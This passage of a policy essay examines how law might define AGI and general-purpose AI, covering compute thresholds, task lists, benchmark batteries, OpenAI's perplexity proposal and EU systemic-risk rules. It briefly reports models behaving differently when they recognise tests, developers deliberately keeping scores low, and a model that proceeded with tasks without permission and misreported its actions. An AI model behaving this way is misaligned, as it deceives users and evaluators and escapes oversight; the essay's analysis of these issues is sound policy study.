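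Musk said he would appeal. According to The Conversation's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, an appeal court would probably consider only a narrow legal question, such as when a reasonable person should have realised that OpenAI had changed. An appeal is therefore unlikely to produce a judicial definition of AGI.

### What carries over to public law

The terms that OpenAI and Microsoft substituted for AGI give some support to the case for keeping it out of legal triggers. OpenAI's payments now depend on a date and a cap, both of which an accountant can check. Earlier, in October 2025, the companies replaced Microsoft's reported ban on developing AGI with limits on training compute, at least where Microsoft used OpenAI's technology. Although they had far more information about the models than any legislature has, they chose training compute as a proxy, as the EU and California did.

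The contract's history shows that the companies preferred other conditions, but it does not prove that a court or panel could never have applied the definition of AGI. Microsoft had a commercial reason to remove the clause, which would have threatened its investment even with a perfectly clear definition. OpenAI gained the freedom to sell through other clouds in the same deal.

A law that placed heavy duties on developers of AGI would reverse the incentives in the contract. OpenAI stood to gain from a finding of AGI under the contract, so Microsoft feared that OpenAI would declare it too early. Under such a law, a developer would gain by denying that it had built AGI. If the law left the decision to developers, regulators might wait a long time for the first declaration. Brockman would probably have spoken less enthusiastically about the "AGI era" if those words had made OpenAI liable to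 a fine.

OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote their AGI terms in 2023, October 2025 and April 2026, trading them against money, shares and access to technology. A company bound by a statute cannot renegotiate wording that becomes inconvenient. It has to comply, challenge the law in court or persuade the legislature to change it, and it may have to stop a project while it waits. Microsoft also accepted the vague clause voluntarily, in return for access to OpenAI's models, whereas a statute binds companies that never agreed to it and got nothing in exchange.

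Legislators have some advantages over the two companies. They can give the decision to someone with no financial stake in the answer, require developers to hand over unfavourable test results, and set deadlines and a right of appeal. They also have to publish their definition, whereas Microsoft and OpenAI could keep theirs private for almost seven years while outsiders argued about whether a model met it.

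## Writing a legal test for generality

The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft ended up depending on dates and amounts of money. A legislature can't regulate broadly capable models that way, because it first has to identify them. The EU and California both require a model to be general, but they rely on training compute for the threshold. How well compute substitutes for a measure of generality depends on how closely the two are correlated.

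### Where compute and generality come apart

Narrow models can use a lot of compute, like the hypothetical weather model in the European Commission's guidelines, but they can also be worrying when they use very little. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) reports that specialised biological tools generally take about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, and that the quality of their data matters much more. A compute threshold low enough to cover these tools would also cover many small laboratories.

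Broad models can be small. Hooker (2024) points out in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that Llama-3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has over 22 times as many parameters. Parameter counts exaggerate the difference, because a small model can have a long training run. By the usual rule of thumb, Llama-3 8B took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train and Falcon, with about 3.5 trillion training tokens, took about 3.8 × 10^24, so the weaker model still used about five times as much compute. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are only a year or less behind the frontier.

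Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a law firm's note, points out that a developer could use distillation to stay below 10^25 FLOP with a model nearly as capable as the original, although the EU could still classify that model as posing systemic risk based on benchmarks.

Developers can also improve a model after its main training run with little additional compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can raise performance by as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, although fine-tuning usually takes only about 1% of the compute of the main run. A model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP might then perform like one trained with 10^25 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP, while its official compute total would rise only to about 2.02 × 10^24 FLOP.

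Extra computation at the time of use has a similar effect. A model can reason for longer, or make many attempts at a problem and choose the best. Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this could raise a model below a training threshold to the level of models above it. But a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual computation might waste most of it. A regulator could also count this computation, but a model's legal status would then depend on how each customer used it.

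That kind of computation is getting cheaper quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of research by Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Costs fall more slowly for game-based puzzles (7- to 10-fold a year) and faster for mathematics (16- to 19-fold).

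These figures measure the price of using a model, not the compute needed to train one, so they do not imply that the EU should divide its threshold by 13 every year. They matter more for Ord's argument. If a given score costs $1,300 a task today, it should cost about $100 next year and $8 the year after, so a workaround that only a rich laboratory can afford now soon becomes an ordinary expense. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports Epoch AI's caveat that developers may tune models to popular benchmarks, though this cannot explain the whole fall in price. It also reports that the cost of training frontier models has risen about 3.5 times a year since 2020.

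### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean more capability, and more capability tends to mean more risk, but all three relationships are loose. They still defend using compute because a regulator can get the figure early, cheaply and with little dispute.

Developers can estimate compute in advance, as the European Commission points out. They cannot easily reduce it to avoid regulation, because a model trained with less compute and the same algorithms will generally be less capable. A benchmark score is easier to manipulate. A cloud provider can also confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model or its data. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. A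 company that rents 1,000 of them would need about a year to reach the EU threshold of 10^25, so if it rented them for only six months, its invoices could show that it had not crossed the threshold.

For these reasons Heim and Koessler recommend compute as an initial filter. Crossing the threshold should lead to notification and closer testing, and the test results should determine which safeguards are necessary. They compare this with the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives extra duties to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Regulators use that figure to decide which platforms to examine, although a platform doesn't suddenly become dangerous at that size.

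Hooker thinks compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". No government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP over some other number, and researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Models far below either threshold already produce toxic text and leak personal data. Hooker also cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people target it, and warns that loose rules for counting FLOP encourage manipulation.

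The objection about toxic text and leaked data seems the weakest, because other rules can address those harms, and Heim and Koessler think most AI rules should not depend on compute at all. The objection about prediction is stronger, but it only partly supports Hooker's conclusion. If nobody knows which abilities a training run will produce, any particular threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but that uncertainty is also a reason to notify a regulator before the run starts.

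Whether compute is a suitable test depends on what the law requires of developers above the threshold. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that a duty to register a model has little downside, whereas restrictions on how a company may release a model call for careful cost-benefit analysis. Compute is good enough for registration, since a developer wrongly covered by the threshold only has to do some paperwork, but it is much less suitable for deciding whether a company may sell its product.

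None of this shows that compute measures breadth. Heim and Koessler rely on research about general-purpose models, so they assume that somebody has already decided the model is general-purpose.

### Four approaches to "distinct tasks"

Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023), in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, tried to make that decision possible while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. They had evidence that companies needed help. In a survey about an early draft, 45% of EU start-ups thought that their systems were general-purpose and another 13% were unsure. The paper describes four approaches:

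| Approach | What a regulator would check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | How many tasks on an official list the system can perform | The list needs constant updating |
| Performance | How well the system performs the tasks | Somebody has to set a pass mark for each one |
| Adaptability | Whether the system can learn a new task from an instruction or a few examples | Some broad systems do not learn this way |
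| Emergence | Whether scaling up has given the system abilities that smaller versions lacked | Nobody can reliably identify these in advance |

Uuk and colleagues suggest that a system should count as general-purpose if it passes the threshold for any one approach. This looks like a mistake, because the loosest threshold would then decide most cases. They point out that a rudimentary autocomplete program could in theory write the rest of any report, though badly. Such a program might pass on quantity and so count as general-purpose even though it fails on performance. They also say the approaches work best together, which is more promising. A legislature could require a system to perform many tasks and perform them well.

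Adaptability comes closest to describing what makes general models hard to regulate. AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game, ran on GPT-3, and players found that the right prompts let them use it for other things GPT-3 could do. A face-recognition system has no such hidden uses. Emergence is less useful as a legal test. It suggests that a system is general, but a system without it may be general too, and a company would have to train several sizes of the same model to look for it.

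### Counting tasks

Counting the tasks a system can do seems the most natural test of generality. Uuk and colleagues discuss Nicolas Moës's proposal to define a system as general-purpose if it could foreseeably carry out at least ten tasks from an official EU list without substantial modification. Moës offered this as a temporary definition and preferred requiring a minimum score on a standardised EU test.

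The EU has no official list of tasks, and existing lists differ greatly in detail. O*NET, a US database of occupations, has about 19,500 task statements, which it also groups into about 300 broader work activities. Ten tasks would be 0.05% of the statements or 3.3% of the activities. Some statements also overlap. For example, "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them are separate entries, so a system could score twice for the same skill.

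No list can avoid this problem completely, because people can describe the same activity at any level of detail. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) gives the example of a language model whose use could be described as "social media", which sounds very general, or "next-token prediction", which sounds very narrow. Counting uses in the broader way would also make encryption software more general than a chatbot, because encryption is part of almost everything online. The paper leans towards counting the tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform. Encryption software would then count as narrow, since users can ask it only to encrypt and decrypt. But the count would depend on the interface, so a company could call a model narrow just by putting it behind a menu with three buttons.

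A regulator would have to choose one list, publish it and accept that its categories are partly arbitrary. O*NET's 300 activities would be a reasonable start, because the people who compiled them had a different purpose and no stake in which AI models a legal test would cover.

The regulator would also have to decide how to weight the tasks. Suppose a list has 100 tasks, of which 70 involve language and 10 each involve images, sound and planning. A text-only model that passes only the language tasks, but all of them, scores 70%. If the regulator first averages the results within each of the four domains, the same model scores 25%. Neither method is neutral, because counting every task equally favors models that are good at whichever domain is split into the most tasks, while counting every domain equally gives the ten sound tasks as much weight as the seventy language tasks. BIG-bench, a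 set of 213 tasks that Uuk and colleagues also consider, avoids this choice only because it was designed for language models.

### Combining benchmarks

A regulator could instead give models a battery of benchmarks and combine the results. The European Commission's research service has published two studies that do this, both by outside experts whose views are not necessarily the Commission's. One contains the four-domain test by Burden and colleagues, which combines a model's domain scores into a single measure of generality.

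Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, deal with the systemic-risk class. The abstract in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* outlines their method, which uses principal components analysis. The procedure goes roughly like this:

1. Choose a diverse set of existing benchmarks.
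2. Collect the scores of many models on all of them.
3. Find the weighted combination of benchmarks that best captures how the models differ. If models that are good at mathematics are usually good at coding and science too, all three get substantial weight.
4. Use the combination to give each model one score, or a few.
5. Compare the score with those of the most advanced models.

This bases the weights on data instead of legislators' choices. But the weights depend on which models and benchmarks are included, so a developer could dispute that selection instead. The method also gives no weight to a benchmark on which every model does equally badly. An ability that all current models lack, such as some kinds of long-term memory, would therefore not count until one model acquired it.

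A combined score measures a model's overall capability, which is not quite the same as its breadth. A high average can hide a serious gap in one domain, as it can in Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score. The simplest remedy is to require a minimum score in every domain as well as a minimum average.

The number of users is another possible criterion, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. It may well help to predict how much harm a faulty model could do, but it doesn't measure generality, since a model that only transcribes speech could have a hundred million users.

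### What can go wrong in the test room

A model may do well on a test because its training data included the questions. This can happen by accident, since many benchmarks are on the web and developers collect much of their data there. A regulator could keep the questions secret and replace them regularly, but developers would then find it harder to predict whether their models would pass. Publishing a practice version with similar questions would help.

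Developers are likely to cheat by lowering their models' scores rather than raising them, because the law would impose duties on models that count as general. Uuk and colleagues warn that developers could deliberately keep a model below a threshold. A company might train its model to refuse half the tasks on the list and remove the refusals later. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* predicts that they will get better at recognising one.

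Even an honest developer can get a misleadingly low score. Heim and Koessler note that small changes in the wording of a question can change the results a lot, and that it is difficult to prove a model lacks an ability. Because a failure may only reflect a bad prompt, a regulator should count the best result anyone can get, including after some fine-tuning. A success is good evidence of ability if the questions have not leaked.

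The best result also depends on the software around the model, as GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. A law could specify a standard set of tools and a spending limit for each task. But if prices keep falling 13-fold a year, a $10 limit will allow performance next year that costs $130 now. A model could fail this year and pass next year with the same parameters, because running it had become cheaper.

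Timing is the hardest problem to fix, because most of these tests need a model that is finished or at least partly trained, and by then somebody may have stolen it or used it inside the company. This is why Heim and Koessler exclude capability tests from the initial filter, although they consider capabilities a better guide to risk than compute.

### Leaving it to experts

A legislature could let a panel of experts look at all the evidence and decide case by case whether a model is general-purpose. The EU can designate models with systemic risk this way, but only general-purpose ones, under Article 51 as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu.

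A panel could notice what a fixed test would miss, such as a model that refuses suspiciously many easy tasks, or a three-button menu in front of a chatbot. But its decisions would be harder to predict. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025) criticise the "know it when you see it" approach to systemic risk because it gives little practical guidance. The same criticism applies to generality. Publishing the reasons for each decision would let developers compare their models with earlier cases, and a deadline for each decision would also help. A panel also needs qualified people, and Hooker reports a severe shortage of technical AI staff in government. Designation therefore seems better suited to a few unusual cases than to every new model.

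### A definition that moves with the frontier

Any fixed compute threshold will cover more models as developers spend more. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 will exceed 10^26. In August 2026, the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* criticized California's threshold, which Illinois has since adopted, for the same reason. The think tank wants Congress to direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly.

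Capabilities are a better basis for a legal definition than compute, and a technical agency can revise a definition faster than Congress can. But the Center for Data Innovation doesn't specify which capabilities should count or how to measure them, so its proposal leaves most of the difficult work to the agency.

Others have suggested definitions that would update automatically. Heim and Koessler mention a threshold set at one-tenth of the compute used to train the largest model. If that model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. If the largest model's compute then rose fourfold in a year, roughly the historical rate, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10^26, and an unchanged model trained with 10^26 FLOP would no longer meet it.

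Hooker prefers a threshold set at a percentile of the models released each year, ranked by an index of several measures rather than by compute alone. The number of models covered would then depend on what counts as a model. If developers release 200 models in a year, the top 5% is 10 models. If they also release 1,000 minor variants of small models, the top 5% becomes 60, and the law covers 50 more models because of unrelated releases.

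Moving definitions, such as the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities, are good at keeping the regulated group small. That is useful if the main concern is a regulator's workload or the unknown abilities of the newest models, but not if it is a known danger such as biological weapons. A moving definition also needs a scale for ranking models, so it cannot replace a measure of generality.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit superintelligence

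In November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also proposed limits that depend on a scale. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for evolving limits on "how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman favour perplexity as the measure, alongside other evaluations, and call it their "closest approximation of model IQ".

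Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI reports its logarithm, which is the average of the following quantity over all the tokens in a test set:

−ln(probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next)

If a model gives every correct token a probability of one half, its log-perplexity is −ln(0.5), or about 0.69. Lower scores are better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The right-hand column converts them into the typical probability of the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

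| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major mathematical results | About 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects new transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

Pachocki argues that new abilities have repeatedly appeared as perplexity fell, though nobody could predict which ones. Perplexity has some advantages over compute, since it reflects better algorithms and data and a developer can check it during training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes an employee of the evaluation group METR who, speaking personally, considers it "directionally much better than just compute" because so much progress comes from using compute efficiently.

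But perplexity covers only the main training run. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning step by step greatly increases a model's abilities without reducing its perplexity. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's perplexity scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because nearly all the progress came from later training and reasoning. Under a perplexity limit, those two models would have counted as about equally capable.

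Scores are also hard to compare across companies, because models divide text into tokens differently and each developer uses its own test data. Microsoft's AI chief raised the same objection, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI's published scores are based on tests on its own internal code, which outsiders can't use to check a rival's model. Code is also an odd choice for measuring general intelligence, and Pachocki concedes that it is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3. A regulator could fix some of these problems by testing models on a large, secret and varied set of new texts and scoring them per character instead of per token.

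No set of texts would provide the comparison with people that Altman and Brockman want. A log-perplexity of 0.70 is not above or below human intelligence in any obvious sense, because people do not think by assigning probabilities to tokens. Somebody would have to test models against people on other tasks and work out which perplexity corresponds to which level of performance, and better training methods could change the answer every year. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, also notes that the proposal has no initial limit, no body to check compliance and no penalty. Perplexity is therefore far from usable as a legal test, though it may be a good number for companies to share.

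### Five models and four tests

Some invented models show how much the choice of test matters:

- **Weather model.** It took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train and only forecasts the weather.
- **Small broad model.** It took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP and does many things fairly well.
- **Distilled model.** It took 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP and learned mainly from the outputs of a frontier model.
- **Frontier model.** It took 2 × 10^26 FLOP and is the best available.
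- **Bundle of tools.** It consists of 200 narrow models, each trained with 10^23 FLOP, and a simple program that sends each request to the right one.

The four tests are:

- **Compute:** at least one model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train.
- **Task count:** the product competently performs at least 150 of 300 listed work activities.
- **Battery:** the product averages at least 60 out of 100 across four domains (search, language, learning new tasks and reasoning), with at least 40 in each.
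- **Moving test:** the product's battery average is at least 90% of the best product's. The frontier model averages 90, so the pass mark is 81.

| | Compute | Task count | Battery | Moving test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather model | Yes | No (1) | No (average 0) | No |
| Small broad model | No | Yes (160) | Yes (average 62, lowest 48) | No |
| Distilled model | No | Yes (220) | Yes (average 84, lowest 76) | Yes |
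| Frontier model | Yes | Yes (250) | Yes (average 90, lowest 84) | Yes |
| Bundle of tools | No | Yes (200) | No (average 62, lowest 5) | No |

The tests agree only on the frontier model, which is also the one that nobody would need a test to identify.

The weather model passes the compute test because compute doesn't depend on what a model learned. Legislators can easily fix this by adding a separate requirement that the model be general, as the EU and California do.

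The small broad model is general but far from the best. Whether a law should cover it depends on the duties the law imposes. Basic documentation makes sense for any model that other companies will build on, so the task count or the battery is a sensible test for that duty. For expensive safety evaluations, the moving test is probably closer to what legislators want.

The compute test's most serious failure is that it misses the distilled model, which is nearly as good as the frontier model. The distilled model's developer could more than quintuple its training compute without crossing the threshold. The moving test covers the model now, but may not for long. If a new model averages 96, the pass mark rises to 86.4 and the distilled model no longer passes, even though its abilities haven't changed.

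The bundle has the same average as the small broad model but scores only 5 for learning new tasks, because none of its tools can do anything its maker did not plan. Without the minimum for each domain, it would pass the battery. It would also pass the compute test if the law added up the compute from all the training runs, since 200 runs of 10^23 FLOP total 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The task count covers it because customers can use it for 200 kinds of work.

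Excluding the bundle seems right if the reason for regulating general models is that their makers cannot foresee how people will use them. The bundle's maker can list its 200 uses, and a regulator can examine the risky ones individually. If the concern is how many jobs or services depend on one product, a task count is the better test.

### Combining the tests

Heim and Koessler's idea of an easily applied filter followed by a closer look can remove most of these disagreements. A law could require developers to notify the regulator before any training run above a compute threshold, and before distilling any model that the law already covers. The regulator would then give the trained model a secret set of tests, using standard tools, with a minimum score in each domain. An expert panel could add or remove unusual cases, but it would have to publish its reasons and meet a deadline.

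Under such a law, the developer of the weather model would notify the regulator and have no further duties once the model failed the battery. The distilled model would be covered despite its low compute. The bundle would not be covered unless the panel found a reason to include it. The small broad model would probably go unnoticed, because its developer would have no duty to notify anyone, but the panel could require testing if the model turned out to be more capable than expected.

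The duty to report distillation would be the hardest part to enforce. A developer can collect another company's outputs through ordinary customer accounts, and the finished model may contain no clear proof that it was trained on them. The law would also need to set a minimum amount of distillation that must be reported. Otherwise the duty would cover every student who fine-tuned a small model on a few hundred chatbot answers.

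## Is AGI the right word for models with systemic risk?

A regulator could use compute filters, tests and expert panels to pick out broadly capable models without deciding whether any of them is AGI. Some people would still call the regulated models AGI, and there is a reasonable argument for doing so:

1. The rules apply to these models because they are general.
2. General ability brings dangerous ability with it.
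3. The gravest risks that the rules name are those that people have long raised about AGI.
4. Developers say that AGI is what they are building.
5. So AGI describes what the rules are about.

A loose description is enough if "AGI" is only a search keyword, but using the term to trigger legal obligations requires a stronger argument.

### The rules apply because the models are general

The European Commission says it needs rules for general-purpose models because people can use them for "a variety of tasks" and other companies build many different systems on them. Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024), in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, observe that lawmakers more widely are increasingly considering regulating AI as a technology and not only in particular applications.

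Schuett similarly thought that lawmakers would gain little by defining specific applications of AGI, because its main feature is generality. A broad chatbot causes the same difficulty well before it reaches human level, so general-purpose models and AGI have something important in common.

However, generality alone triggers only the lighter duties. A mediocre chatbot can be as general as the best model in the world, but normally only the best model has the heavier duties. Hacker and colleagues read the AI Act as also requiring a systemic-risk model to match the capabilities of the most advanced models and to pose an actual systemic risk. On their reading, a leading model with near-perfect safeguards might not count as a systemic-risk model.

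Defenders of the term "AGI" can reply that the systemic-risk rules still apply only to general models, which is true only if "general" means able to do many tasks.

### General ability and dangerous ability

EU legislators assumed that more capable models are more dangerous when they wrote in Recital 110 of the AI Act that systemic risks "increase with model capabilities and model reach". The Beijing company Moonshot AI provided some of the best evidence for this assumption in October 2026.

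Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model that anyone can download, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data and from the practice environments used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), but kept the general coding material. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reported that Moonshot then compared the model with a similar version trained without this filtering. On a test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, the unfiltered version scored 90.5% and the filtered one 81.0%.

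The filtering doubled the share of marks the model missed, from 9.5% to 19%. But its score of 81% is still high, and far above the 33% that TNW reported for its predecessor. As with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, most of the model's hacking skill seems to come from general skill with software.

Another possible explanation is that Moonshot missed some of the cyber material in its training data. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reported that this material had become embedded in the general data. The result would then be weaker evidence that general coding skill is enough for hacking. This makes little difference to a regulator, because either way a developer who wants a model that is good at programming will probably get one that is good at hacking too.

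General ability is only loosely linked to danger, though. Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, finished just behind the leading American models on many benchmarks, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, found it well behind the most capable models at hacking. Anyone who ranked models by general ability would have overestimated how dangerous Kimi K3 was in this respect.

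A model can also be dangerous without being general. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* divides a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. By its ratings, the protein model ESM3 could make four of them easier, including designing the agent and turning it into a weapon. These ratings are subjective, and the paper cites other researchers who think that current biological tools are unlikely to add much real-world risk.

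The smallest version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters and is free to download for research. The paper puts its training compute at 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, but that figure probably belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. With the 771 billion training tokens that the paper reports, the usual rule of thumb gives the small version only:

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (771 × 10^9) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

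If this is right, the version easiest to misuse is well below even the 10^23 FLOP of training compute that the Commission uses to identify general-purpose models.

Narrow hacking tools are a similar case. The Indian Express reported that China had proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of AI tools that help find vulnerabilities. As reported, the draft identifies these tools by what they do, so it would cover a program that can only write malware.

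None of this refutes the claim that general ability brings danger, since narrow tools can be dangerous too. General and narrow models can also make each other more dangerous. The ESM3 paper notes that a chatbot with its safeguards bypassed could teach a novice much of the biology needed to use ESM3, though it could not provide a laboratory. The claim therefore holds as a tendency, and a fairly strong one for hacking, but it gives no reason to leave narrow models unregulated.

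### The risks people have long raised about AGI

Recital 110 of the EU's 2024 AI Act includes loss of control and models that copy themselves, which are old worries about AGI. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), by Everitt, Lea and Hutter, surveyed research on such dangers and said that "public policy on AGI does not exist", meaning that it was rarely separable from policy on AI as a whole.

In *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*, the legal scholars Salib and Goldstein (2024) call proposals against the misuse of AI "welcome but insufficient" while leading companies race towards AGI. They cite surveys in which AI researchers put the probability of humanity losing control of future AI at 19%. Rules against misuse target human wrongdoers, so they would do little about a system that caused harm autonomously. The EU's systemic-risk rules cover both misuse and harm that a system causes autonomously.

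Tech Policy Press' *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* accepts that "systemic risk" echoes the concerns of AI safety researchers, but objects that the Act does not engage with their basic concepts, such as alignment, control and corrigibility (whether a system lets people correct it or switch it off). The objection goes too far, because recital 110 mentions control and human intent. But a recital imposes no duties, and the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) uses none of these concepts.

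"Systemic risk" also has a history unrelated to AGI. Hacker and colleagues trace the term to finance, where it came to mean the danger that one failure spreads until the whole system breaks down. They criticise the AI Act for tying the risk to the abilities of single advanced models, when research on finance has focused on how institutions interact. If hundreds of banks used the same unremarkable AI model to assess loans, and it made the same mistake at all of them, that would be a systemic risk in the financial sense, but nobody would think of it as an AGI problem.

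Models can also raise the old worries about AGI before AGI exists. Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September because in tests it sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission and did not always report accurately what it had done. OpenAI could identify the problem and act on it without deciding whether the model was AGI.

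A defender of the term might say that the problems expected from AGI are appearing early. That seems fair, and it justifies saying that the rules address risks *associated with* AGI, but a model can pose those risks without being AGI.

### What developers say they are building

OpenAI's charter makes AGI the company's goal, and its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" in September 2026. It may seem odd for regulators to avoid a word that the companies they regulate use to describe their own work.

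But the companies don't use the term AGI consistently. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "not a super useful term" in 2025, according to CBS News' *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know*. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) notes that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has said he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of it.

Infobae distinguishes three things people may mean by human-level AI: a system that does well-defined work under human supervision, one that can be trusted to work unsupervised, and one that surpasses all humans, usually called superintelligence. Infobae thinks Brockman very probably meant the first, while people who deny that AGI has arrived mean one of the other two. A regulator who borrowed the term from Brockman would also have to find out which he meant.

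Companies are also much more careful in documents that can get them sued. Caporal's *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* describes a count by The Motley Fool, an investment company, of terms such as "AGI" and "superintelligence" in filings with the US securities regulator. Of 515 large listed companies, 437 mentioned AI in their 2026 annual reports, but only Meta used any of the AGI terms. Nvidia's chief executive announced on social media that AGI had arrived, but his company's annual report did not use the word. The count leaves out AI developers that do not file with the regulator.

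A developer's ambition to build AGI, even if sincere, is a poor description of its products. A drug company may aim to cure cancer but sell mostly painkillers, and the regulator still has to classify those products as painkillers. Developers' statements are better evidence of where they are heading, which is a good reason to start supervising them early.

### Does the conclusion follow?

The four premises are roughly true if we read them as modest claims, but together they do not show that AGI describes the regulated models. The main problem is that the first premise is true when "general" means "able to do many tasks", but in the conclusion the word has to mean "as capable as a person at most of them".

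A model can be well short of human level and still have all the duties of the EU's systemic-risk class, because the law compares it with other models and not with people. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* counts GPT-4 and similar models among those that already qualify for the class, yet GPT-4 scored only 27% on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, on which 100% means AGI.

The Commission's language fits this reading. Its *AI Continent Action Plan* linked a possible leap towards AGI to the next generation of frontier models, although some existing models were already above the systemic-risk threshold.

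One could still say that the systemic-risk rules are partly "about" AGI, since part of their purpose is to prepare for it. Drink-driving laws are similarly about preventing crashes, but they apply to drivers with too much alcohol in their blood, most of whom have not crashed. It is therefore sensible to mention AGI when explaining the law, but wrong to use the word for the models the law covers.

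Legal writers mostly seem to follow this division. In *Regulating Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, Mahler (2022) discussed EU policy under the heading of AGI and asked whether it was relevant to a technology that might never arrive. But he was writing about the 2021 draft of the AI Act, which did not yet contain rules for general-purpose models. Later articles on those rules tend to use the statute's vocabulary. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* lists "General-purpose AI" among its keywords, and *LLMs meet the AI Act* lists "general-purpose AI model". Neither lists AGI, nor do Hacker and colleagues.

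The legal works that do use AGI as a heading are generally about the more distant future. Gong and Cheng list it as a keyword for an article on how today's rules for generative AI may need an overhaul because of what AGI brings "in the future". Astromskis (2027), in *Regulation of Artificial General Intelligence*, proposes a new legal framework based on the "singularity scenario". The Law Society of Ireland called AGI "as-yet undeveloped" when it warned that the Act might not foresee it. These few works are not a survey, but filing the systemic-risk rules only under AGI would hide them from many of the lawyers who need them.

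### What the word would cost

The most obvious drawback of AGI as a legal term is uncertainty, although the existing terms are not clear either. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the AI Act "institutionalises" uncertainty by making systemic risk a flexible but uncertain legal category. But the Act pairs that category with a presumption at 10^25 FLOP, which most developers can use to tell whether their models qualify. AGI has no such threshold, so replacing one vague term with the other would make the law less certain.

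Law can deal with a disputed idea without making duties depend on the disputed word. Under the EU's data protection law, a company's duties depend on whether it processes "personal data", which the law defines, rather than on the word "privacy". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who want researchers to abandon AGI as a goal, cite work suggesting that disagreement about the meaning of "privacy" is useful because it lets the concept adapt to new circumstances. This is a fair point about ideals, but it doesn't show that legal duties should depend on a disputed term.

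Another argument against the term is that it feeds hype. Hanna and Bender call AGI a vague term that serves as "a means to avoid accountability" while technology companies take in billions of dollars. The Motley Fool's count gives their suspicion some support, since 14 companies described AGI as an opportunity in their filings and only six as a risk. If the EU put a model in an official class called "AGI", the developer would have to do more paperwork, but the label would also be much more useful for marketing than "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk".

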